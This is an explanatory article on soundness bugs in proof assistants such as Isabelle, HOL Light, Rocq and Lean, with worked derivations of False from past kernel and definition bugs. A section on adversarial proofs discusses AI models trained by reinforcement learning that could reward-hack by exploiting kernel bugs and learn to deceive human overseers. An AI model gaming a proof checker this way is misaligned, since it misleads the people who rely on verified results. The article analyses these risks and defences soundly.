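# Soundness bugs in proof assistant kernels and formally verified toolchains

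## What a machine-checked proof asks its reader to trust

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step against the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments too long for referees to check. Engineers use them to prove that a compiler or an operating system meets its specification. Widely used examples are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and HOL Light. In each, a part of the program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, and readers of a checked theorem rely on the kernel instead of following the proof themselves.

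The Kepler conjecture shows why someone would want a machine-checked proof. It states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales submitted a proof in 1998, and after five years the referees had found no error but said they were only 99% certain. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof for machine checking and finished in 2014. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, by Adams, reports that the main text alone came to about 1.3 billion elementary inference steps. Nobody can read that many, so readers need some other reason to believe the result.

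*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) divides the problem of whether to believe such a proof into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", concerns whether the files really contain a derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can settle. The second, "What theorem is it?", concerns whether the formal statement means what its author claims, which no machine can settle because the intended meaning is informal. Soundness bugs fall under the first question.

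### From the user's text to the kernel

People rarely write proofs in the language that the kernel checks, so software has to fill in the details they leave out. A HOL Light user can type "for all numbers x and y, if x < y then x ≤ y" in one short line, but when Adams prints the same statement with every type and bracket written out, it takes up six lines.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes a proof. A parser first turns the user's text into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands abbreviations, works out the types that the user left implicit and runs tactics, which are small programs that construct parts of a proof. It produces a term in a much simpler core language, which the kernel checks against that language's rules. A buggy tactic may produce an invalid term, but a correct kernel will reject it, so even a large, complex elaborator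 with many bugs cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

Théry's *Trusted Extension in Coq* gives about the smallest possible example, a proof that 2 = 2. The user types one instruction, to apply the principle that everything equals itself. The front end adds what the instruction left out, the type of natural numbers and the number 2, and Coq stores a term consisting of the principle, the type and the number. The kernel only has to check that this term proves 2 = 2.

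Rocq and Lean use dependent type theory, a logic in which types can depend on values, as the type of lists of length n depends on n. A proposition is a type whose elements are its proofs, so a term can be a proof. Types themselves belong to types called universes, which are arranged in levels so that no universe contains itself. HOL Light and the most common version of Isabelle use higher-order logic, in which statements can quantify over sets and functions as well as individual objects.

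Proof assistants differ in how much work they leave to the kernel. A recursive definition that never terminates amounts to a circular argument, so a system based on type theory has to exclude it. Lean's elaborator translates every recursive function that the kernel is to reason about into safe forms that the kernel already supports, so the kernel needs no separate termination test. Rocq's kernel has such a test, called the guard checker, which accepts a recursive definition only if it is sure to terminate, so the guard checker's code must also be correct.

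### Two designs for a small trusted core

In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant at Stanford, LCF (Logic of Computable Functions), stored every step of every proof, which filled the memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that dozens of researchers shared the laboratory's computer, which could address little more than a megabyte. Milner decided that the successor, Edinburgh LCF, would keep the theorems and discard the proofs. His colleague Mike Gordon described this as "like a mathematics lecturer using a small blackboard".

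The system then needed another way to guarantee that a stored theorem had been proved. Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type, a type whose values other code can use but cannot build from scratch. Only kernel functions can create a theorem, and each one carries out a single rule of inference. In this arrangement, called the LCF design, a tactic can call the rules in any order and any number of times, but the programming language's type checker stops it from producing a theorem in any other way. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes that system's kernel as about 400 lines of code with ten primitive rules. One rule yields t = t for any t, and another derives s = u from s = t and t = u. Three axioms (statements accepted without proof) and two principles for introducing definitions complete the logic.

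N.G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1968, took the opposite course and kept the proof. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk write that a proof assistant satisfies the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small independent program can recheck its proofs. The checker can be small even when the proof runs to several megabytes, because the checker only confirms that each step follows a rule and doesn't have to search for the proof. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant entirely can write their own checker.

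Paulson and Harrison disagree about how much the two designs differ. Paulson treats them as alternatives, since an LCF system gives a sceptic no certificate to check. Harrison sees them as closer, because an LCF proof does exist, though only while the kernel performs it, and modest changes to the kernel will make it write out the steps. Actual systems mix the two. Rocq stores its proof terms, yet Adams also counts its kernel as LCF-style. Isabelle can generate full proof terms for independent checking, though Paulson notes that it normally keeps minimal ones to save space. For the study of bugs, the practical difference is whether a record of the steps survives. If the kernel makes a mistake and there is no record, a second program can only recheck a fresh run.

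Kernels described as "small" also vary widely in size. For versions from about 2014, Adams counted 900 lines in HOL Light's logical core (a broader count than Harrison's 400) and about 13,000 in Coq's. Adams found it hard to tell where Isabelle's core ended, and estimated roughly 18,000 lines for a wider portion of the system. A patient reader can get through 900 lines, but according to Adams, very few people fully understood the cores of Coq and Isabelle.

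### What lies underneath and alongside

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a verified result to hold: the kernel, the compiler that translated it, the operating system and the processor. Harrison concedes that there is no fully satisfactory answer to a sceptic who doubts the layers below the kernel. Pollack thought them a minor worry in practice, because one can run the same checker with different compilers and on different machines, and Pollack found it "incredible" that independent platforms would err in the same way. Changing platforms does not protect against a bug in the checker's own code, which is present on every machine that runs it.

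Code outside the kernel can also compromise it. HOL Light's users write their proofs in OCaml, the same language as the kernel, and Adams pointed out that OCaml then allowed programs to modify strings after creating them. A user's code could therefore change the name of a constant inside a finished theorem, and the kernel had no protection against this. In the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one contributor says that Rocq's elaborator is in theory outside the trusted computing base, but that it shares memory with the kernel, so an overflow in the elaborator can corrupt the kernel. Another contributor objects to calling the elaborator untrusted, since anyone who relies on Rocq must at least trust it not to behave in undefined ways.

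How much these leaks matter depends on who wrote the proof. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers distinguish honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead. They put AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed in the malicious category. For an honest proof in everyday work, they consider the editor's double check mark sufficient. For a possibly malicious one, they recommend Comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox (sealed off from the rest of the computer) and rechecks it with several kernels. Even then, they say, the reader has to assume that the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, the code connecting Comparator's parts is correct, no bug is common to all the kernels, and the theorem statement means what it appears to mean.

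### How one wrong equation proves everything

A soundness bug is a defect that lets a system accept a proof of something that does not follow from its logic. Carneiro (2016) remarks in *Talk on Formal Verification* that people usually demonstrate one by proving a contradiction. The standard form is a proof of False, a proposition that should have no proof.

Any other proposition follows from a proof of False in one step. HOL Light defines False as the statement "for every proposition p, p holds", so anyone who has proved it can replace p with any proposition, such as 2 + 2 = 5 or the claim that a certain compiler has no bugs. In Rocq and Lean, False is an inductive type, a data type defined by its constructors, and it has none. Proving something about every element of an inductive type requires handling one case per constructor. False has no cases to handle, so a single element of it yields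 a proof of any proposition.

Some forty years ago Lawrence Paulson, who later created Isabelle, made a mistake in LCF that shows how small a soundness bug can be. The term λx.x stands for the function that returns its input, and λy.x for the function that ignores its input and returns x. Since the name of an input makes no difference, λx.x and λy.y are the same function, and a kernel needs a test that recognises this. A correct test pairs the two inputs, x on the left with y on the right, and uses that pairing to compare the bodies.

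Paulson's code contained a shortcut to save time. If two pieces of a term were the same object in memory, the test declared them equal and looked no further; programmers call this pointer equality. The body of λx.x is the variable x, and so is the body of λy.x, and both may be one object in memory. The shortcut therefore declared the two functions equal. What it skipped was the check on where each x comes from: in λx.x it is the input, while in λy.x it is a free variable, one that comes from outside the function. The rest needs only sound rules:

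1. The kernel accepts (λx.x) = (λy.x).
2. Apply both sides to some term a, which gives (λx.x) a = (λy.x) a.
3. Evaluate. The left side returns a. The right side discards a and returns x. So a = x.
4. Nothing restricts the free variable x, so the kernel allows any term of the same type in its place. Take True for a and False for x, and the result is True = False.
5. True has a proof, and equals may replace equals, so False has a proof.

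Every rule after the faulty comparison worked correctly. Pointer equality itself did not cause the bug either. HOL Light's kernel also compares pointers in the function that substitutes one type for another, but Harrison explains that this comparison only avoids rebuilding a term that has not changed.

### The kinds of failure

Paulson's slip was a fault in the kernel's code. A reader can also come to believe something false for other reasons, and a list of "soundness bugs" means little unless it distinguishes these causes.

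The logic itself may be inconsistent, in which case even a kernel with no bugs will accept a proof of a contradiction. Harrison cites early versions of HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light, which let a user define a constant with an expression containing a type variable that did not appear in the constant's own type. Suppose the constant c is defined as "the type A has exactly one element", where A can be any type. Then c is true if A has one element and false if A is the type of numbers, and since c is the same constant in both cases, this is a contradiction. A user can also make the logic inconsistent by adding a contradictory axiom, but that is not a fault in the system if it reports the axiom.

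A sound logic may also have a faulty implementation, which is a kernel bug in the strict sense. The LCF slip is an example, since Paulson's shortcut got the renaming of variables wrong. According to Harrison, almost all implementation bugs in the various versions of HOL have also involved variable renaming. He adds that a faulty logic is not always easy to tell from a faulty implementation when no one has written the logic down rigorously enough to compare the two.

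Readers may also have to trust shortcuts around the kernel. Some proofs depend on long computations, which kernels run slowly, so Lean lets users compile and run the computation and accept the answer as an axiom. They then rely on the whole compiler, and on every hand-optimised replacement for a library function being equivalent to the original. If the compiled code returns a different result from the one the kernel would compute, a user can prove something false. Up to version 4.28, Lean recorded all such steps under one axiom. Since 4.29, each computation has its own, so a reader can see which results depend on compiled code. Rocq also has fast evaluators, but a contributor to the Rocq forum thread counts them as part of the kernel. The same mistake could be counted as a kernel bug in Rocq and a compiler bug in Lean, so comparisons of the two systems' bug totals call for caution.

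An audit command may fail to report an assumption. Lean's *#print axioms* lists the axioms on which a theorem depends. For an ordinary finished proof, the list holds at most three standard ones: that equivalent propositions are equal, the axiom of choice, and a principle about quotients. A gap in the proof appears as an extra axiom named *sorryAx*. Pollack observed in 1997 that the reader has to rely on such a tool because the proof is too long to search by hand. The Rocq thread includes a warning that the equivalent command, *Print Assumptions*, can be unreliable when a development uses modules, with advice to run Rocq's separate checker instead. Rute (2025) argued that a serious proof checker for Lean should not build on *#print axioms*, since it is user-interface code with possible bugs. When such a command leaves out an axiom, the kernel has made no mistake, but the omission is still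 a soundness issue because the system has presented as proved something that follows only from an unreported assumption.

A proof can be correct even though its theorem does not express what the author or reader had in mind. This is not a soundness bug, because the theorem does follow from the logic. Paulson nevertheless considers it the most important concern, above any doubt about kernels, and finds it most acute where the theorem describes something in the real world. He complains that people in computer security have often formalised protocols in dubious ways that favoured the result they wanted.

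A reader can also misunderstand a proved statement because the system displays it misleadingly. Adams constructed a HOL Light variable whose name is the text "for all y, y", written in the system's notation. The theorem that some number equals this variable is trivial, but it is displayed as "there is an x such that every y equals x", which is false for numbers. Freek Wiedijk named this defect Pollack-inconsistency. By the definition that Kubota quoted on an Isabelle mailing list, a system is Pollack-consistent if it correctly parses the formulas that it has printed. Adams replied there that this property does not guarantee a faithful display, because a system could print "true" as "false", read "false" back as "true", and still pass. Pollack proposed an official syntax simple enough for a reader to understand exactly how the printed formula corresponds to the one inside the machine. Some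 of Lean's external checkers now offer something close to this by printing a theorem in raw form, unaffected by any notation that the proof's author has defined.

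## The main views on how far checked proofs can be relied on

In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked the Isabelle mailing list whether any theorem prover gave stronger guarantees of soundness than Isabelle, and whether anyone had evidence that the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied that he had never seen soundness bugs spoil a piece of work. Pollack recommended rechecking proofs with an independent program. Ramana Kumar pointed to provers that came with correctness proofs of their own. Adams warned that companies would one day pay contractors for proofs, and that some contractors would cheat.

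People who build and use proof assistants still disagree in roughly these ways, though their arguments have become sharper since AI systems began writing proofs and searching kernels for bugs.

### A tiny kernel and honest toil

Paulson told Schmalz that the damage he had seen came from "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". A better kernel would not have prevented that damage. Paulson still called soundness vital, but he complained that people expect it to excuse them from knowing what they are doing.

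In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that the kernels of systems like Lean and Rocq contain too much. He was responding to a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that Kumar had published five days earlier and Lean's kernel had accepted. Paulson borrows a comparison from Bertrand Russell, who in 1919 likened postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to honest toil. An implementer who wants to offer data types or recursive functions can commit the theft by writing code for them into the kernel, or do the toil of constructing them from the few principles the kernel already has.

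Suppose, for example, that a user wants to define the even numbers by two clauses: 0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. Let F be the operation that turns a set X into the set containing 0 and also n + 2 for every n in X. F is monotone, meaning that if X is contained in Y, then F(X) is contained in F(Y). By a standard theorem, every monotone operation on sets has a least fixed point, the smallest set X for which F(X) = X, and here that set is the even numbers. The induction rule also follows: if 0 has some property, and n + 2 has it whenever n does, then every even number has it. The kernel needs no code for inductive definitions, because it only checks an ordinary proof about sets.

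A sound system has to reject some recursive definitions. For example, f(n) = f(n) + 1 would make 0 equal to 1. Rocq relies on its guard checker to reject such definitions, and a gap in the guard checker can make a contradiction provable. In Isabelle, software outside the kernel looks for a relation with no infinite descending chains, such as "less than" on the natural numbers, and shows that every recursive call moves down it. The software then proves by induction that a function satisfying the equations exists. No function satisfies f(n) = f(n) + 1, so no such proof exists. If the software has a bug, the definition fails and the logic stays consistent.

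Paulson admits that this kind of work "really is like breaking rocks". In the 1980s he did it for Martin-Löf type theory, an ancestor of the logics of Rocq and Lean, and derived a large class of terminating recursive functions from what the theory already contained. Years later he found a paper that cited him for extending the theory with recursion. He thought its writer could not imagine anyone obtaining recursion without adding it.

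He is just as sceptical about storing proofs so that a second program can recheck them. Since the LCF design makes stored proofs unnecessary, he regards them as a burden, like a spare car that one tows everywhere and that won't start when the first car breaks down. He adds that storing proofs causes the failures it is meant to guard against, because only the logics that store proofs seem to need everything in the kernel.

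That last step is the weakest in his argument. Lean stores proof terms, yet its elaborator already translates recursive functions into simpler forms before the kernel sees them. Paulson says he is not sure why dependent type theories cannot derive such things from a more basic calculus, and there is now some evidence that they can. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five very basic types. However, the tool provides each type's computation rules only as proved equations, whereas Lean's kernel applies the rules of a built-in type automatically.

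Paulson recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He says Isabelle has had more bugs than either, though still few.

### Many checkers and quick repair

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and co-founded the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it, expects kernels to have bugs. AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, and de Moura (2026) observes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's kernel is software too. His answer is to avoid relying on any single program to decide whether a proof is correct.

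Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, includes a command that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. A stricter setting also runs four more kernels and a version of the official kernel that aborts if it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer. De Moura asks users to report any disagreement between the kernels, since it means at least one of them has a defect.

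The Lean FRO also supports outside experts who look for bugs or write new kernels. It adds past exploits to the tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers that had 36 entries in December 2026, according to Breitner. After someone reduced Kumar's false disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

De Moura and Paulson disagree most directly about stored proofs. LCF systems often run users' code in the same program as the kernel. Adams wrote in Schmalz's thread that he could prove False in HOL Light with about five lines of code and leave no trace in the system's state. Harrison's consistency proof for HOL Light's kernel does not rule this out, because such code bypasses the rules of inference. Makarius Wenzel, an Isabelle developer, answered that such gaps would be easy to close in Isabelle "if they were of practical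 relevance", but that there were more important things to do.

A checker can examine a stored proof outside the program that produced it, where none of the author's code is running. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, counts this separation among the main advantages of proof terms. De Moura also calls it misguided to restrict Lean's metaprograms, which some people had suggested because Kumar's false disproof needed one to send a malformed definition straight to the kernel. An attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions whatever the elaborator does.

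Paulson's point about dead weight still has some force for very large developments. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to more than 13 million lines, and another Lean project exceeds 50 million. De Moura concedes that external checking in its current form will not scale to developments of that size. The Lean FRO is working on compact file formats and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

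### Proving the checker correct

A third group thinks more testing and more kernels only lower the odds of an error. They want a verified checker, with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, so this disagreement is partly among colleagues. He writes that using several checkers has worked well for years, but that "the real fix" was always a verified checker.

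His reasons concern the logic itself as well as programming mistakes. A correctness proof of this kind typically builds a model, a mathematical interpretation in which everything the checker accepts is true and False is not. The model also addresses the worry that the logic may be inconsistent, which extra kernels for the same logic cannot do.

Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project formalises Lean's type theory in Lean and includes an unfinished proof that a checker implements it. The checker contained the same bug that Kumar exploited, because Carneiro had modelled its treatment of inductive types on the official kernel. The correctness proof had not yet reached that part, and de Moura says that trying to complete it would have exposed the mistake. If so, the episode supports this group's argument, since the proof would have caught a bug that reimplementing the kernel did not. The MetaRocq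 group has taken the same approach to Rocq, formalising its type theory in Rocq and proving a type checker correct against it.

Kumar has held this position since at least 2012, when he referred Schmalz to Milawa, a prover that verifies itself, and to Jitawa, the verified software on which Milawa runs. He later co-wrote Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He also has a commercial interest, though this doesn't affect whether his argument is correct. His company uses Candle, so he stands to gain when people lose confidence in unverified kernels, and he used the false Collatz disproof to publicise the company's launch.

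Paulson and de Moura both partly accept the case for verified kernels. Paulson calls Candle "the ultimate" choice for soundness. De Moura added four kernels to Lean, and two of them, including Breitner's con-leche, have correctness proofs.

### Proofs from an adversary

Nearly everyone who used a proof assistant before the 2020s wanted to know whether their theorem was true. A soundness bug harms such a person only if a mistake in their argument happens to trigger it, which is unlikely. Someone who only wants a proof accepted can look for a bug first and build the proof around it. A kernel could therefore serve honest users for decades without incident and still accept a false proof from the first person who tried to exploit it. On this view, Paulson's observation that soundness bugs have spoilt no real work is true but gives little basis for predicting what will happen next.

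Adams made the argument in Schmalz's thread, with contractors as the adversaries. He compared the lack of concern about soundness bugs to attitudes in the 1970s and 1980s, when he was sure people had dismissed the risk that anyone would exploit security holes in computers.

AI training can create a different kind of adversary. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour is rewarded. Lean suits this well because it can grade proofs automatically. But if the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, a proof that exploits a kernel bug is rewarded as much as a valid one. Models trained this way have often learned to pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking and which can happen without anyone intending it. The people most worried about this add that a model that had learned to get false proofs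 past both a kernel and its human overseers would have learned to deceive people in general.

They also note that a proof's author can do a lot before the kernel is involved. Lean runs arbitrary code while it processes a file, and that code can change the meaning of ordinary notation, including the command that declares a theorem. ACL2, an older prover, lets users declare a "trust tag", after which they are responsible for soundness. A careful colleague would read the tagged code closely, but an automated pipeline may not. Kernels also have defects to find. In January 2026, the public issue tracker of Agda, another system based on dependent types, listed 74 closed and 9 open issues under the label "false".

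Few people who argue this way want to abandon proof assistants. Some believe that Lean is closer than most other software to withstanding an adversary, and blame the remaining gaps on a lack of effort. Two of them have placed a small bet on whether Lean's experts will accept a flawed AI-generated proof.

Breitner doubts that AI agents exploiting bugs in Lean are a threat yet. As of December 2026, he had not seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful exploit would look like any other accepted proof until somebody examined it.

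### Where the views part

People in this debate disagree about how often kernels fail and why, though none of them claims that kernels are free of bugs. Paulson counts few failures in Isabelle and fewer in HOL Light, and credits small kernels for this. Breitner says that Lean also had very few soundness bugs for many years, followed by a short spike in 2026 that affected other proof assistants too.

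Breitner attributes the spike to AI models that had become good at finding bugs. If so, most of the bugs were there all along, and earlier counts were low partly because people had searched so little. A list of known bugs may also be long because a team publishes everything it finds. In 2012 Adams was already asking developers to do so, and he paid $100 to anyone who found a new weakness in his own prover, HOL Zero. If kernel size is what matters, as in Paulson's explanation, an equally determined search of HOL Light should find far fewer bugs, which Breitner's explanation does not predict.

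De Moura's approach depends on how often two checkers accept the same bad proof. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same bad proof only once in a million. This calculation assumes that whoever wrote the proof was not trying to exploit the bugs. In the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), Lean's developers acknowledge that one proof can exploit a kernel bug and an unrelated bug in an external checker, as Kumar's did with nanoda, a checker written in a different programming language. Paulson says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. De Moura sees Kumar's proof as support for independent checkers, because it needed two separate bugs and the current version of nanoda had already fixed one of them. He adds that nanoda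 caught all the further kernel mistakes that an OpenAI researcher then found with an AI system.

It is also unclear how much assurance a verified checker provides. Breitner wanted a program whose approval "really really means the proof is ok". But the correctness theorem covers only the checking algorithm, not the compiler that turns it into a running program, which is why De Moura says that con-leche is "not bulletproof". The Lean FRO's remedy is to run it beside a translation into another programming language, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to occur in both. The correctness proof also relies on the consistency of set theory and on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof.

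Soundness bugs may be the wrong concern, because a correctly checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, lists questions to ask before believing an AI-generated Lean proof. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

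Longer statements are harder to judge. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. To know what the proof establishes, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, presumably because a wrongly defined group would most likely make the statement false. This reasoning works only if the kernel is sound and so cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

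## Isabelle and the HOL family: contradictions admitted through definitions

Paulson credits small kernels for the good record of HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle. But a kernel's inference rules only derive theorems from other theorems, and users also need to introduce new constants and types. Each definition adds an unproved equation. If the system accepts an equation that cannot be true, users can derive False from it by valid inference steps. Several of the best-known contradictions in these systems arose this way.

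### What makes a definition safe

A constant definition has the form c = t, where c is a new name and t is an expression built from things the system already has. Ideally, c only abbreviates t, so replacing c with t turns any proof that uses c into a proof without it. Logicians call such a definition a conservative extension because it adds no new theorems in the old vocabulary. Conservativity is stronger than consistency, which only requires that False stay unprovable.

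A definition c = t can't serve as an abbreviation if t contains c itself, as in "c = not c", or if t contains a free variable. For example, c = x would make c equal to both 0 and 1, since x can stand for either.

A user defines a new type by picking out part of an existing one, such as the even numbers from the natural numbers. The system then adds axioms for two functions that translate between the new type and the chosen part. The user must first prove that the part has at least one element, because every type in higher-order logic has one. Without this requirement, a user could define a type of numbers that are both odd and even, and the logic would imply that such a number exists, which is a contradiction.

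HOL88, Mike Gordon's HOL system of the late 1980s, failed to check a less obvious condition, that every type variable on the right of a definition also appears in the type of the constant on the left. Harrison cited this flaw in early versions of HOL, where a single constant was true for one type and false for another. When the type variable has to appear in the constant's type, each type gets a separate instance of the constant, and the instances can differ without contradiction.

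### Overloading and Obua's finding in 2005

Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle built on higher-order logic, also lets a constant have different definitions at different types, which is called overloading. A user can declare the symbol + without defining it, then define it for integers and, much later, for a new type. Overloading makes type classes possible. A class might contain every type with an associative +, and a theorem proved once for the class holds for each type in it. Isabelle's library for mathematical analysis depends heavily on such classes, as Kunčar and Popescu (2019) note in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*.

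Rocq avoids trusting overloading by translating it away, passing the operations of a class as extra arguments. Isabelle's developers built overloading into the logic instead, because they wanted users to be able to define types that use overloaded operations, such as a type of search trees ordered by whatever ≤ means for the entries. Under Rocq's translation, that type would take ≤ as an argument, and higher-order logic does not let a type depend on a term.

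An overloaded constant no longer has a single expression that can replace it, so definitions must meet two further conditions. First, they must not overlap. If one definition covers all pairs that begin with a number and another covers all pairs that end with a number, both apply to pairs of numbers and may disagree. Second, repeatedly replacing constants by their definitions must eventually stop.

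Makarius Wenzel proved in 1997 that overloading was safe, but for a simplified system in which users supplied all of a constant's definitions at once and defined no types. When Steven Obua took up the problem, he found that the real system hardly checked overloaded definitions at all. Isabelle2005 accepted a property c with these two definitions:

1. For a pair made of a list and an element, c holds exactly when it holds for the list with that element added at the front.
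2. For a list, c holds exactly when it fails for the pair made of the list's tail (everything after the first element) and its first element.

The list containing only x has the empty list as its tail, so by the second definition c holds for it exactly when c fails for the pair of the empty list and x. By the first definition, c holds for that pair exactly when c holds for the list containing only x. So c holds for this list exactly when it does not. Neither definition refers directly to the instance it defines, and only a check that follows the chain through both would reject them.

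Obua wrote a termination checker as a separate extension. No algorithm can decide termination for every set of overloaded definitions, so Wenzel restricted the permitted definitions enough to make termination decidable, drawing on work by Florian Haftmann, Obua and Christian Urban. The resulting check has been part of Isabelle since the 2007 release. It followed chains of dependencies from constant to constant, but not through types.

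### Kunčar's circular definition

In 2014 Ondřej Kunčar found two gaps. One was a mistake in the termination checker, which he fixed, and he proved the new version correct. The other was the omission of types, which he and Andrei Popescu made public in a 2015 conference paper that they later extended into a journal article.

Their example begins by declaring an overloaded constant. Only its instance at the type of truth values, called c here, matters. This instance must be either True or False, but no definition yet determines which.

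1. Define a type T from the set {True, c}. The set contains True, so it is not empty, and Isabelle accepts the type.
2. Count the elements. If c is True, the set contains only True, and T has one element. If c is False, the set contains True and False, and T has two. So T has one element exactly when c is True.
3. Now define c as the statement "T does not have exactly one element". Since T has either one or two, c is True exactly when T has more than one.
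4. Suppose c is True. Then T has one element by step 2, so by step 3 c is False.
5. Suppose c is False. Then T has two elements by step 2, so by step 3 c is True.
6. Both cases are impossible, and there is no third, so False has a proof.

Each definition looks harmless by itself. The definition of T mentions a constant that the user has already declared, and the definition of c contains no extra variables. Together they are circular, because c depends on T and T depends on c. Isabelle's check missed the circularity because it did not follow the dependency through T.

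Peter Lammich posted a variant that is harder to detect to the Isabelle users' mailing list. It keeps T as before and works for any statement P, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. It defines c to equal P if T has one element and "not P" if T has two. If T has one element, c is True by step 2, and c equals P, so P is true. If T has two, c is False, and c equals "not P", so P is again true. P is therefore provable in either case. Because Fermat's Last Theorem is true, these definitions do not make the logic inconsistent, so a search for a contradiction would never expose them, although they amount to a hidden axiom. Lammich's example shows why conservativity matters, since a definition may leave False unprovable and still let its author derive a theorem without a real proof.

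### The repair and the consistency theorem

Kunčar and Popescu proposed recording types and constants in one dependency graph. If a definition of u mentions v, the graph gets an arrow from u to v, and the system rejects any definition that completes a cycle. In the example, the definition of T adds an arrow from T to c. The definition of c would add an arrow back to T, so Isabelle now rejects it.

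The code change was small because the existing graph did not require its nodes to be constants. According to notes published with the patch, which share the paper's title, *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, the main step was to keep the names of types and constants separate. The notes also report no observable slowdown in a test on the whole Isabelle distribution and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments. In his experiments, Kunčar found no circular definitions, deliberate or accidental, in either collection.

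The accompanying theorem states that definitions are jointly consistent if no two of them overlap and the dependency relation terminates. The usual consistency proof for higher-order logic first interprets every type as a set, then the constants as elements of those sets. Overloading rules out that order because the size of a type may depend on the meaning of a constant. Kunčar and Popescu therefore interpret types and constants together, in stages, starting from those that depend on nothing else. Termination guarantees that this procedure never uses a meaning it hasn't yet assigned. They interpret only types without variables and treat a general statement as true when all its instances are.

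The theorem covers developments built only from definitions and deductions, not those with user-added axioms. Popescu gave an example on the list. For any finite, consistent set of definitions, there is a number N such that adding the axiom "no type has exactly N elements" causes no contradiction. But if a user then defines a type with N elements, which is normally harmless, a contradiction follows.

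### Was it a soundness bug?

In September 2015, when the patch had been available for more than half a year, an argument broke out on the list where Schmalz had asked about soundness three years earlier. Kumar wrote that he had just shown his colleagues a proof of False in Isabelle2015 that raised no warning and used no declared axiom. Many of the colleagues were surprised and wanted to know why the developers had not adopted the patch.

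Wenzel, who managed Isabelle's releases, denied that anything was broken. The manual described type definitions as "axiomatic", meaning that the system did not fully check them and users were responsible for avoiding nonsense. In his view, the new check was an added feature, and the real problem was social, because experienced users misunderstood what the system did.

Paulson wanted the check and thought it had already been added, but he did not want to call its absence a soundness bug. He reserved that term for cases where "a valid expression or proof state is transformed into something wrong". In his view, Isabelle had only failed to forbid nonsensical definitions. In the 1990s it had openly allowed cyclic definitions, and when the developers tightened the checks, they found that nobody had made one by mistake. Paulson regularly saw a more ordinary failure, in which someone proves that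 a mechanism works whenever its state is well formed, but defines "well formed" so that no state can satisfy it.

Popescu answered that users are responsible for writing meaningful definitions, but the logic should guarantee that those definitions are consistent. He said he had learned from Paulson's own papers and books that this guarantee distinguishes a definition from an arbitrary axiom. Adams made the same distinction and cited the HOL88 repair as a precedent. Tobias Nipkow, another of Isabelle's principal developers, said the issue "endangers the very core of what we are doing".

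Others doubted that accidents were as unlikely as Paulson believed. Johannes Hölzl worked closely with Isabelle's type classes but still found parts of their hierarchy unclear. The hierarchy was large enough to fill a huge poster when printed. He worried that a user with good definitions might import an unlucky combination of files, and that Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic proof finder, would then derive False from the combination. Paulson replied that Sledgehammer generally lists the facts it used, so a user can notice one that does not belong.

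The dispute affected the security certification of PikeOS, an operating system whose developers had written its models and proofs in Isabelle. Burkhart Wolff was on the team seeking the certificate, and he had to debate the paper at length with evaluators who had heard about it. His team had already banned the risky combination of commands from its own files, but his colleague Holger Blasum reported that the ban only made people more curious. Paulson sympathised but warned against promising anybody absolute certainty.

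Wenzel added the check within days, and it appeared in Isabelle2016, but the argument resumed on the same list in August 2016. Kunčar suggested treating a definition as a rule of inference that takes a theory and yields an extended theory in which c = t is a theorem. Gordon's HOL systems work this way, so in them a definition that yields False is an ordinary failure of inference. Wenzel replied that in Isabelle a definition extends the theory and is not an inference, and that Kunčar was describing a different system. For Paulson, a genuine soundness bug is one that even the most careful user cannot escape, as with some bugs in PVS, another proof assistant.

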